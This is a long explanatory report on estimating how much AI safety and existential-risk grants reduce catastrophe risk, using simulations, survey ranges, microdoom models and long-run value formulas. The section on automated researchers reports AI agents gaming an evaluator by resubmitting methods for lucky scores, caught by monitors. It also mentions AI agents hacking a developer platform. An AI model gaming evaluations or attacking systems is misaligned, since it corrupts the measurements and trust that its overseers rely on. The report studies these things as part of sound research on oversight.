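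Duffy applied the surveyed researchers' range to projects that succeed. A donor who instead treats 10 basis points as the average for all projects would, in this scenario, overestimate the effect by a factor of about 15. The earlier worked example used it as the average, which gave $122 per life saved. With Duffy's probabilities and a backfire half the size of a success, saving a life costs about $1,900.

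How long the effect lasts also matters. Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and a new law cuts it by 1% in relative terms. If the next government repeals the law after five years, the law will have removed about half a basis point of risk. If the law lasts a century, it removes nearly 10 basis points.

Rethink Priorities built all of these parts into its Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model (2023), which compares existential-risk projects with projects for global health and animal welfare. Each run of the simulation goes roughly as follows:

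1. The program draws at random whether the project has an effect and whether that effect is good or bad.
2. It draws the size of the effect from a range, as a proportional change in the yearly risk. The change lasts at most a few decades.
3. It draws what happens to humanity. In most runs, people survive the period whatever the project did, or a catastrophe happens despite it, so the project gets no credit. In a few runs the project makes the difference between survival and extinction, in one direction or the other.
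4. It counts the years of life gained or lost, by default over the next thousand years and with a population no larger than the Earth can support.

The first version repeated this 150,000 times and reported the result in DALYs averted per $1,000.

For a very large project on AI misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend), the default settings gave a 97.3% chance of no effect. Any effect had a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad, with bad effects 30% as large as good ones. So the project succeeded in 1.89% of runs and backfired in 0.81%. The expected reduction in risk was 0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3), or about 1.6% of what a success would achieve.

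One reader objected that more than $8 billion should buy better than a 3% chance of success. Rethink Priorities replied that money can help only if alignment is hard enough that others won't solve it without the grant, but not so hard that no sum would solve it. Even then, somebody would have to get the solution adopted. But Rethink Priorities also conceded that a few billion dollars would probably "shake things up", so it would also be plausible to assume a higher chance that the money has some effect and a lower chance that the effect is good.

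The same reader calculated from the settings that the project would achieve "about 0.6% reduction in existential risk" over the next century, for $8 billion to $20 billion. If this is a relative reduction and the baseline risk is 10%, the project removes 6 basis points, or 0.3 to 0.75 basis points per $1 billion. If the reader meant 0.6 percentage points, it removes ten times as much. Both figures fall within the range that researchers give in surveys, so the default isn't especially pessimistic.

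The defaults are weak evidence, however. The large AI project had a lower chance of success than the small one, and when a reader questioned this, the team agreed it made little sense. Another reader noticed that a project against natural disasters came out about as cost-effective as the two AI projects, although natural extinction risks are thought to be far smaller. This was partly because the simulation also counts catastrophes that leave survivors. With the default settings for natural disasters and for biological risks, much of the benefit over the next thousand years came from preventing these smaller catastrophes. Rethink Priorities meant the defaults to reflect the best evidence and expert opinion, but its staff couldn't agree on the values and told users to put very little trust in them.

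### Why the average depends on a few runs

In the simulation, rare combinations of extreme inputs supplied a large part of the expected value, a finding that matters whatever the defaults. Rethink Priorities found this even for some of the less speculative projects, where results too extreme to fit on the charts could account for much of the average.

The problem is worse for existential risk. When users extend the simulation far into the future, the average over 150,000 runs can be positive one time and negative the next. It stabilizes only after billions of runs.

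The settings for the large AI project show why. In a batch of 150,000 runs, the project succeeds about 2,835 times and backfires about 1,215 times. Suppose that a success lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and a backfire raises it by 0.03. Then successes prevent extinction in only about three runs per batch, and a backfire causes extinction in about one batch in three. If humanity spreads through the galaxy in one of those runs and dies out after a few centuries in the others, that one run determines the average, and the project looks disastrous if the run is a backfire.

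More computing time fixes this kind of instability but does not help with choosing the ranges. If most of the value comes from the far end of a range, the answer depends largely on where the range stops, and for inputs like the speed of space settlement there is almost no evidence about where that should be. Rethink Priorities also drew each input independently of the others. If projects are more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would expand fastest, the expected value could be hugely negative, even with the same ranges.

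### General spending: the institutions estimate

The 2023 simulation covers projects that directly lower the near-term risk of extinction. It doesn't cover attempts to improve how governments and companies make decisions, which might lower several risks at once. The Effective Institutions Project, a working group that looks for ways to improve such decisions, estimated what spending on these attempts might achieve.

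The group listed 1,207 institutions, narrowed the list to 77 and profiled 41. It then modelled what a large philanthropic investment could do at each of the 41, allowing for how hard the institution is to influence and for improvements that would have happened anyway. The group put the total chance of an unrecoverable disaster over the next century at about 8%, and estimated that work on all 41 institutions could reduce this by up to 1.2 percentage points. The top ten institutions, which include OpenAI, DeepMind and the US National Security Council, accounted for over 70% of the estimated reduction.

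For example, in the estimate for the Executive Office of the US President, the office seems to account for about 0.45 percentage points of existential risk. Reform would remove half of this, but 40% of the improvement would have happened without the grant. The grant would therefore reduce existential risk by 0.45 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.135 percentage points, or 13.5 basis points.

The cost of this is less clear. The Effective Institutions Project wrote in its summary that $100 million a year could eliminate as much as a tenth of all existential risk over a century, which is a little under one percentage point (100 basis points). If that spending continues for the whole century, it totals $10 billion, and each $1 billion reduces the risk by about 10 basis points. If each of the ten institutions needs $100 million a year, the total is $100 billion, and each $1 billion reduces the risk by about 1 basis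 point.

A reader raised these possibilities and was told that the model assumes a single commitment of $100 million for each institution. Ten commitments cost $1 billion, so the estimate is about 100 basis points per $1 billion. The reader was also warned that the model was mainly for ranking institutions, and that nobody had put much effort into getting the absolute numbers right. The group had already called the estimate "extremely rough, please-don't-take-these-numbers-literally" in its summary.

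The warning is worth heeding because the estimate is ten times the top of the range that surveyed researchers give for an effective project. At that rate, $8 billion would remove the entire 8% risk. But even in the group's own model, spending $3.1 billion on the 31 institutions outside the top ten would remove at most 0.36 percentage points, or about 12 basis points per $1 billion.

The exercise took 250 to 300 hours and the model has more than 1,700 variables, so the group spent an average of at most about ten minutes on each. For 24 of the 41 profiles, the author had no special knowledge of the institution and relied on desk research. The ranking may still be useful, because an error that inflates every institution's figure by the same factor doesn't change the order. But a donor who wants to compare work on institutions with work on biosecurity or AI safety needs accurate absolute numbers.

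### Research on problems of unknown difficulty

A further problem with research is that nobody knows how much work a solution will take. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that we can infer something about the returns from this uncertainty. Suppose we have no idea whether a problem needs $100 million of research, $1 trillion, or something in between. Then it seems reasonable to think the solution is as likely to cost between $1 billion and $2 billion as between $10 billion and $20 billion. Each doubling of total spending therefore adds the same amount to the chance of success.

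If the difficulty lies somewhere between $a$ and $b$, the chance that a total of $z$ is enough is

$$P(z)=\frac{\ln(z/a)}{\ln(b/a)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{dP}{dz}=\frac{1}{z\,\ln(b/a)}$$

The first expression grows with the logarithm of spending, so people call the returns logarithmic. The second is the value of the next dollar, which is inversely proportional to total spending. If the field has ten times as much money, an extra dollar does a tenth as much.

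Suppose that the field will have spent $10 billion by the time it needs a solution. With the range above, its chance of success is 50%, and another $1 billion raises that by about one percentage point. If the chance of extinction is 20% without a solution and zero with one, the baseline risk is 10%, and the extra $1 billion reduces it by about 21 basis points. That is twice the top of the surveyed range, but the calculation assumes that everyone adopts the solution as soon as it exists. If the chance of that is one in ten, the reduction is about 2 basis points.

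An advantage of this approach is that the result isn't very sensitive to the range. Raising the upper end from $1 trillion to $10,000 trillion, which makes the problem potentially 10,000 times harder, only halves the value of an extra dollar. When an estimate instead multiplies a chain of guesses, an error of a factor of 10,000 in any one guess changes the answer by the same factor.

The argument also shows why dividing a field's total achievement by its size can overstate what one more researcher adds. Suppose that 1,000 researchers together have a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe, an average of 0.01 percentage points each. The first 500 probably account for much more than half of the 10%. If doubling the field from 500 to 1,000 added only two percentage points, and each further doubling would add the same, then one more researcher would add about 0.003 percentage points, less than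 a third of the average.

This argument assumes that we know nothing about how hard the problem is, but sometimes we have evidence. If several well-funded teams have already failed, we can rule out the easy end of the range, so further money looks better than the formula suggests for the same total spending. A breakthrough that shows a solution is close has the same effect. The argument also treats every dollar as equal, but some work can't start until other work is finished, and extra money won't speed that up.

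It applies least to programs whose tasks are already well understood. A government that stockpiles protective masks for essential workers knows roughly how many it needs and what each one costs. Each additional million masks may be worth about as much as the previous million until every worker has one, after which more masks add very little.

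## Estimating the effect of AI safety grants

AI safety grants pay for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend, training for researchers, and work on policy and security. The methods described so far apply to these grants, but some features of AI make the estimates harder. The danger may come soon and only once. The companies that build AI also fund safety research, and some of that research makes AI more useful and may speed up its development.

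Asteroids are a *state risk*, which builds up for as long as humanity stays exposed, so a defense finished in 30 years would still protect people in every later century. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese 2022) treats superintelligent AI as a *step risk*, a single dangerous transition that ends either in catastrophe or in a well-behaved superintelligence that can prevent most other catastrophes. On this view, safety research that arrives after the transition is worthless.

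### Who already pays for AI safety

Philanthropic spending has grown fast. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, covers the other large donors too, though many of its figures are best guesses:

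| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Smaller funders | about $30 million | about $50 million |
| Total | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion |

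The totals count some money twice, because some funders give through others. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is especially uncertain. The foundation pledged $1 billion in grants over a year, but according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the pledge also covers health research and the effects of AI on jobs and children. Even its "AI resilience" program is broader than AI safety. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists safer models, protections for young users, and preparedness for biological threats as parts of the program.

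Anthropic and its co-founders may provide more money. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, though not necessarily to AI safety. Current giving is a tiny fraction of the 1% of GDP a year that *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds justifiable in most of its scenarios.

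Companies' spending on safety is harder to estimate. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes that a company puts 5% of its computing power into safety research. He also cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years, and a call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. None of these figures measures actual spending. But if a company spends $20 billion a year on computing, 5% of that is $1 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

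If a company would have done the same research a few months later, a grant only makes the research happen those few months sooner. Grants may do more for work that companies have little reason to fund, such as outside scrutiny of the companies themselves. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, describes one case. After AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving had helped to start. Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The episode shows that such a group can be useful at an important moment, but we can't infer from it how much the grant reduced existential risk.

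### Research years per million dollars

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, built models of programs that try to draw people into AI safety research. CAIS measured the programs' benefits in *quality-adjusted research years* (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, starting now, by a research scientist at peak productivity whose ability is average for the machine-learning field, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with manipulated inputs).

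For each participant, the models calculate

$$\text{QARYs}=s\,a\int_0^{60} h(t)\,r(t)\,p(t)\,d(t)\,k(t)\,dt$$

Here $s$ is the weight for the type of researcher and $a$ is ability. The functions under the integral are the share of time spent on research, the relevance of the topic, productivity, the discount for later work, and the chance of still being in the field. CAIS evaluates the expression with and without the program, takes the difference, multiplies it by the number of participants and divides by cost. In its simplest example, a $100,000 program leads 100 researchers to spend 1% of their time on robustness for 60 years. Without discounts, that is 0.6 QARYs per researcher and 60 in total, or 600 per $1 million.

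These are the results for the real programs, along with the cost of simply hiring someone:

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
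| Prize for detecting hidden triggers in AI models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a major AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Hiring a very able scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a very able PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social event is estimated to be about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship, mainly because it costs only about $15 per guest. That implies about 350 guests, each contributing 0.43 QARYs on average, or nearly half a year of research from one evening. This estimate depends on assuming that the guests' choice of topics shifts very slightly for years afterward, and on counting each professor as ten scientists. Nobody measured the shift, and if it didn't happen, the event produced no QARYs.

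The weight for relevance matters as much. CAIS also modelled a hypothetical prize like the one in the table, but on a topic its staff considered ten times as relevant. This prize would cost $15,000 less and produce 490 QARYs instead of 26. The scientist's 84 QARYs also depend on assuming that the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant as robustness.

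CAIS took its inputs from surveys of practitioners and its own staff's views, often after only a moment's thought. It didn't discuss the Atlas figures with the fellowship's main organizers. The models exclude the value of work by lobbyists, officials or politicians. The models are most useful for comparing similar programs, because some of the doubtful weights cancel out.

### From research years to risk

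The models estimate research years, but not how much that research lowers the chance of catastrophe. CAIS considered estimating this effect in basis points and decided that it would require too many strong assumptions.

Some writers have tried anyway, using *microdooms*, each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. A basis point is 100 microdooms, so the surveyed researchers' range of 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion equals 0.01 to 1 microdoom per $1 million. To reach the top of that range, the undergraduate stipends would have to avert about 0.003 microdooms per QARY and the Atlas Fellowship about 0.2. The CAIS models provide no evidence on whether either figure is realistic.

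A simple model from 2023 goes straight from people to microdooms. It assumes that a workforce of 100,000 would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points, that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce, and that 350 people work in the field already. One more career then averts

$$0.2\times\frac{\ln(352/351)}{\ln(100{,}001)}\approx 0.000049$$

or 49 microdooms. (Adding one to each headcount makes the benefit of an empty field zero.) The same formula implies that the first 350 people had already removed about 10 percentage points of existential risk, which few people outside the field would accept. A more recent count puts the workforce at about 1,100, which lowers the figure for one more career to 16 microdooms. A linear version, in which growth from 350 people to 10,000 removes 10 percentage points, gives 10.

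These figures are for an average newcomer. The same author supposed that 10% of researchers do 90% of the good, and that the existing 350 researchers are removing 10 percentage points of risk in total. On those assumptions, the mean is 286 microdooms per person, but the median is 31. One reader objected that estimates built from guesses need a steep discount, citing an argument Holden Karnofsky made when he worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Another pointed out that somebody else would have done much of the research later, and that most papers have little lasting influence.

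A 2026 estimate, *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, makes deliberately skeptical assumptions. Its author, a freshman at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to know what an early-career researcher's work is worth compared with donations to GiveWell's charities. These are the main inputs:

- *Risk.* AI has a 0.75% chance of causing a catastrophe.
- *Effect of the field.* Each doubling of all the safety research ever done removes 5% of that risk.
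- *Contribution.* The researcher works for 3.6 years before AGI arrives and adds 1.7 quality-adjusted years to a field total of about 15,000.
- *Replaceability.* Only 30% of the contribution wouldn't have happened otherwise.
- *Stakes.* A catastrophe would cost about 90 billion lives, most of them in future generations.

The result is $13.6 million for the career. At the author's $4,000 per life, that is 3,400 lives out of 90 billion, or about 0.04 microdooms. Multiplying the inputs by hand gives about half as much. The author now endorses the post only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions imply. A commenter notes that correcting the risk figures, which came from the forecasting group Samotsvety, would favor AI safety more.

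To compare microdooms per career with spending, we need a dollar cost per career. The last column of this table assumes that a career costs $200,000 a year and lasts ten years in the first three rows and 3.6 years in the last.

| Estimate | Microdooms per career | Basis points per $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic, 350 people in the field | 49 | 245 |
| Logarithmic, 1,100 people | 16 | 80 |
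| Linear | 10 | 50 |
| Skeptical estimate of 2026 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

The skeptical estimate falls within the surveyed range, while the other three are 5 to 25 times its upper end. Most of the gap between the logarithmic and skeptical estimates comes from two assumptions. Doubling the field removes 1.2 percentage points of risk in the logarithmic model but under 0.04 in the skeptical one. One career counts as 1/350 of the field in the logarithmic model but as about 1/9,000 of all past research in the skeptical one. Together, these differences account for a factor of about 800.

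One can also skip modelling research and convert a donor's belief about the value of grants into a cost per basis point, though this only restates the belief in other units. Suppose a donor believes that giving $4,250 to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, does as much good as saving 10 to 100 people from dying in an extinction. Since reducing extinction risk by one basis point is worth about 800,000 lives, the donor's belief implies that this reduction costs between $34 million and $340 million.

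Funders tend to publish evidence about earlier steps in the causal chain. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes a training program that takes about 100 scholars a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The program admits 4–7% of applicants, so many alumni might have found such jobs without it.

FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* predicts what individual grants will change. According to its forecast for the Foresight Institute's AI workspaces in San Francisco and Berlin, the 2026 cohort will produce work whether or not the donor gives, and Foresight already had $9.36 million in revenue in 2024. The forecast therefore counts as the donor's effect only extra output, such as additional citations and adoptions by unaffiliated institutions. Forecasters can later check these outcomes, but not their effect on existential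 risk.

Estimates of the effect of AI safety grants remain rare. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, the grantmaker Claire Zabel argues that estimates stay useful for less time in AI than in global health because AI changes so quickly.

### What timelines do to the estimate

Suppose a program recruits undergraduates who will finish their PhDs in eight years. If superintelligence arrives in four, they will contribute almost nothing as researchers. If the arrival date is uncertain, the program keeps some value. Assume the chance of arrival is the same every year. If there's a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives within four years, there's still a 25% chance that the students will graduate before it does. If the 50% point is 20 years away, that chance is 76%. The program's value relative to hiring a researcher who can start today is therefore about three times as high on the longer timeline.

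CAIS applied a similar discount, valuing research 20% less for each year of delay, so work done in eight years counts for a sixth as much as work done today. This is why the Atlas Fellowship does so badly. CAIS credited it with 340 QARYs per $1 million before adjusting for delay, productivity and people leaving the field, and 4.7 afterward. CAIS chose the discount mostly because early researchers attract others, although it noted that shorter timelines would support a higher rate.

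Others think later research is worth more because it can use AI systems closer to the dangerous ones. If its value rises by 20% a year, work done in eight years counts for 4.3 times as much as work done today. That is about 26 times the weight CAIS gives to work done then. This argument is strongest for people who expect dangerous AI to be at least eight years away.

The skeptical estimate assumes that its author's career ends when AGI arrives. The author will graduate in 2029, which leaves 3.6 years of work if AGI arrives in 2033, or around 11 years on the superforecasters' timeline, which runs to about 2040. If AGI arrives before graduation, this method gives the career no value, however large the risk.

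Shorter timelines have also changed how some funders work. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff at Coefficient Giving write that as they came to expect advanced AI sooner, they shifted toward seeking out people to fill critical gaps for which they had no good applications. This takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, so they had to close an open call for proposals. A grant therefore uses scarce staff time as well as money.

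Starting safety work early helps even within the decisive period. Gan simulates an 18-month takeoff in which safety knowledge lowers the danger at every later stage. In his baseline, the company does most of its extra safety work early, using computing power diverted from serving customers. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. If those numbers were right, a grant that made a company 0.1 percentage points more likely to adopt such a plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 1.1 to 2.4 basis points. These estimates rest on a scenario with assumed risks, but they suggest why some funders would rather influence companies' decisions than pay for more research outside them.

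A grant could also reduce risk by delaying superintelligence. McAleese guesses that the risk from superintelligence was 50% in 2022 and that alignment research would reduce it by about one percentage point a year. A week's delay would then reduce the risk by about 2 basis points, provided that research continued at its usual pace and other dangers stayed small. He warns that a delay also leaves humanity exposed for longer to risks from synthetic biology and other technologies, which an aligned superintelligence could help to prevent.

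### How safety work could raise the risk

By the same reasoning, a $100 million project that removes one basis point of risk but brings superintelligence forward by four days would achieve nothing overall, if McAleese's guess is right. Neither the CAIS models nor the microdoom estimates above include any chance of harm. A reader of the skeptical estimate called this its biggest omission and argued that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell.

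Safety advocates may also have sped up AI by drawing attention to it. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* quotes a speaker who relayed the claim that early warnings helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI. The speaker neither endorsed the claim nor said the result was clearly bad, but thought advocates had done little to grapple with it.

The influence of funding is harder to trace than the money itself. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, and Moskovitz joined Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Both companies had promised to focus on safety, and both went on to build some of the world's most capable AI systems.

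Defenders of the grant can reply that other investors would have paid, or that less careful companies would have taken the lead instead. This is plausible for recent years, when companies have raised many billions of dollars, but less so for 2017, when $30 million was a large sum for an AI nonprofit. Nobody knows how the field would have developed without the grant, so an estimator can only choose probabilities that it helped and that it hurt. For new grants, a funder can at least favor projects with little commercial use. Gan's simulations support this caution. In them, committing in advance to a fixed share of safety research has little downside unless the research also advances capabilities.

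Flawed safety research could also lead companies to release a dangerous system by convincing them that it is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could happen when AI agents do the research, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. Many questions in alignment have no clear test of success, so human and AI reviewers could miss the same errors and wrongly conclude that the next system is aligned. This argument is based on the nature of the tasks rather than on a recorded case. The natural response is to fund independent checks and tests that researchers can't see in advance, but these work best for behavior that someone already knows how to measure.

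Political backlash has the least evidence. If voters see AI safety as the project of a few rich donors or of one party, grants for advocacy could make regulation less likely. Forbes India notes that effective altruism, the movement that inspired much of this giving, drew unwanted attention because of its ties to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who went to prison. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, partly to dispel the appearance of a conflict of interest. Neither fact shows that advocacy set back any law. Tuna argues that waiting can cause a worse backlash. She thinks better early rules could have prevented the accidents that led the United States to regulate nuclear power almost out of existence.

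### Automated researchers and the price of research

All the estimates so far assume that people do the research, which may soon be wrong for part of the field. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic and its fellows program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned research to agents running on the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to fix ten known faults in small AI models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

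For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents shared their results and could build on one another's code. They never saw the test questions and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the target's general abilities.

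The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents didn't know about, and worked on larger models. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored and may have won partly by luck. A more informative result is that agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, in 30 runs of each kind.

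An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours cost at most $960, excluding the chips used for training, which is less than one researcher's pay for an eight-hour day. If agents could do all alignment research at this price, a grant would buy about 37 times as many hours. If they can do only half the hours and people do the rest, the total cost falls by just under half. If they can do 90% of the hours, it falls to about an eighth.

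Cheaper research also doesn't necessarily make each dollar more effective. If returns are logarithmic, a grant's effect depends on how much research it adds relative to what has already been done. If research becomes 37 times cheaper for everyone, a grant buys 37 times as much, but the whole field eventually grows too, so the grant's proportional contribution returns to about what it was. Most of the gain goes to funders who act early, before the amount of automated research exceeds all the research people did before it.

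Automation probably lowers the value of training people to propose and run routine experiments, and raises the value of people who can design good tests. In the study, agents that optimized for a single test didn't find methods that generalized, so the results depended on people building several good tests for each fault. Chen and colleagues also warn that harder faults may appear only during tasks that last days, which would make each experiment slower and more expensive.

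Checking the agents for cheating adds to the cost. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported results came from cheating, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. This suggests a company could automate part of its safety work, which would leave less for outside grants to add. But the audit covered only the ten known faults. If the main danger comes from faults that nobody knows how to test for yet, automation at $4 an hour may barely change the cost of reducing that danger.

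## The value of a prevented extinction over the long run

The value of reducing extinction risk by one basis point depends on the size of the future it protects. Matheny, and later Millett and Snyder-Beattie, assumed a fixed future of about 10<sup>16</sup> life-years, so in their estimates humanity survives for a million years or more after escaping one danger. If other dangers continue to arise, preventing one extinction may only delay extinction by a few centuries.

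### The simple model

Toby Ord proposed a simple model that includes the later dangers, and Tom Adamczewski and the philosopher David Thorstad extended it. As Thorstad presents it in *High risk, low reward* (2023), each century that humanity survives is worth $v$, each century brings the same chance $r$ of extinction, and nothing after an extinction has any value. Humanity survives one century with probability $1-r$, two with probability $(1-r)^2$, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

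$$V=v\left[(1-r)+(1-r)^2+(1-r)^3+\dots\right]=\frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a program removes a fraction $f$ of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by $fr$. Survival is worth $v$ for the century itself plus $v(1-r)/r$ for everything after it, which adds up to $v/r$. So the program is worth

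$$fr\times\frac{v}{r}=fv$$

The value of reducing this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how large the risk is. If a program removes a tenth of a 20% risk, it adds two percentage points to the chance of survival and protects a future worth five centuries. If it removes a tenth of a 2% risk, it adds 0.2 points and protects a future worth fifty centuries. Both programs are worth a tenth of a century, and even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one extra century.

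This is a problem for anyone who thinks that the risk is high and that even a tiny reduction in it is worth more than any ordinary charity. With 10 billion people alive, a century contains 10<sup>12</sup> life-years, so removing a trillionth of the risk is worth about one year of one person's life. The problem is worse for absolute reductions, which are worth less when the risk is higher. A reduction of one percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

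But a program can be very cost-effective without having astronomical value. At a constant 20% risk, reducing risk by one basis point is worth 0.0005 centuries, or 500 million life-years. If that reduction costs between $100 million and $10 billion, as surveyed researchers' estimates imply, each life-year costs between $0.20 and $20. Thorstad puts the best global health charities at about $100 per life-year. These programs can therefore still compare well in the simple model, but their advantage depends on how much risk they actually remove.

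### What a time of perils changes

The time of perils hypothesis holds that the risk is high now and will fall to a low level if humanity gets through the present period. In the simplest version, the danger ends after this century and the risk is $r_l$ per century from then on. Survival is then worth $v/r_l$, so the program is worth

$$fv\times\frac{r}{r_l}$$

If the risk falls from 20% to 0.1%, the same program is worth 200 times as much as under constant risk. The value of the future no longer depends on today's risk, so the basic formula works here, and a higher baseline risk makes a grant more valuable.

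Being unsure about the level of a constant risk doesn't have the same effect. A program that removes a fraction $f$ of the risk is worth $fv$ at every level of constant risk, so it's also worth $fv$ on average. The large multiplier requires a gap between present risk and later risk.

If the dangerous period lasts $N$ centuries, the program is worth

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right]+fr(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l}$$

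The second term is the increase in the chance of reaching the safe period, multiplied by the value of that period. The table gives the value, in centuries, of reducing a 20% risk this century by a tenth. The figures come from *High risk, low reward*, except those in the one-century column.

| Risk per century afterward | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
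| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The text of the paper gives 160 centuries for two dangerous centuries followed by a 0.1% risk, but its formula gives 16.)

The danger has to be short as well as temporary. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has that chance every day for a year. The first person should spend heavily on safety, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left. The second term of the formula is largest when $r=1/N$, so if there are five dangerous centuries ahead, the program becomes more valuable as the risk rises to 20% per century and less valuable as it rises further.

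### Growing value and lasting effects

Later centuries might also be worth more than this one. Removing a fraction $f$ of this century's risk is worth $fv/r$ if the value of a century grows in proportion to time, and $fv(2-r)/r^2$ if it grows with the square of time. Cubic growth corresponds roughly to a civilization that settles space at a steady speed in every direction, since the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time.

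At a constant 20% risk, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5 centuries with linear growth, 4.5 with quadratic growth and 60.5 with cubic growth. At 0.2% risk, the corresponding values are 50, about 50,000 and 75 million. So growth makes the result depend even more on risk being low. These figures assume growth starts now, and a delay would reduce them considerably.

Thorstad doesn't think exponential growth can continue indefinitely. If income per person grew by 2.1% a year from its present level, it would exceed 10<sup>100</sup> dollars within 11,000 years.

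A program might also lower the risk in later centuries. In the simple model, removing all risk for the next $N$ centuries is worth $N$ centuries. If the risk starts at 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century. Cutting it by 90% in every century is worth 45 centuries, or 4,500 years, which is far short of the million years in the older estimates.

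### Muñoz Morán's 20 scenarios

The most systematic comparison of these assumptions comes from Arvo Muñoz Morán at Rethink Priorities. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, replaces centuries with years and lets both the risk $r_t$ and the value $v_t$ change over time. The future is worth

$$E=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\prod_{j=1}^{t}(1-r_j)\right]v_t$$

where the product is the chance of surviving to year $t$. To value a program, one calculates this sum with and without the program and takes the difference. The model also includes persistence, the number of years for which the program lowers the risk.

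In one worked example, the risk of extinction is about 0.22% a year for a century, or one in five over the whole century, and then falls to 0.01% a year. A program that halves the risk for five years raises the expected value of the future from 5,116.5 to 5,145.2 years of the present world, a gain of about 28.6 years. If the risk were constant, the same program would add about 2.5 years.

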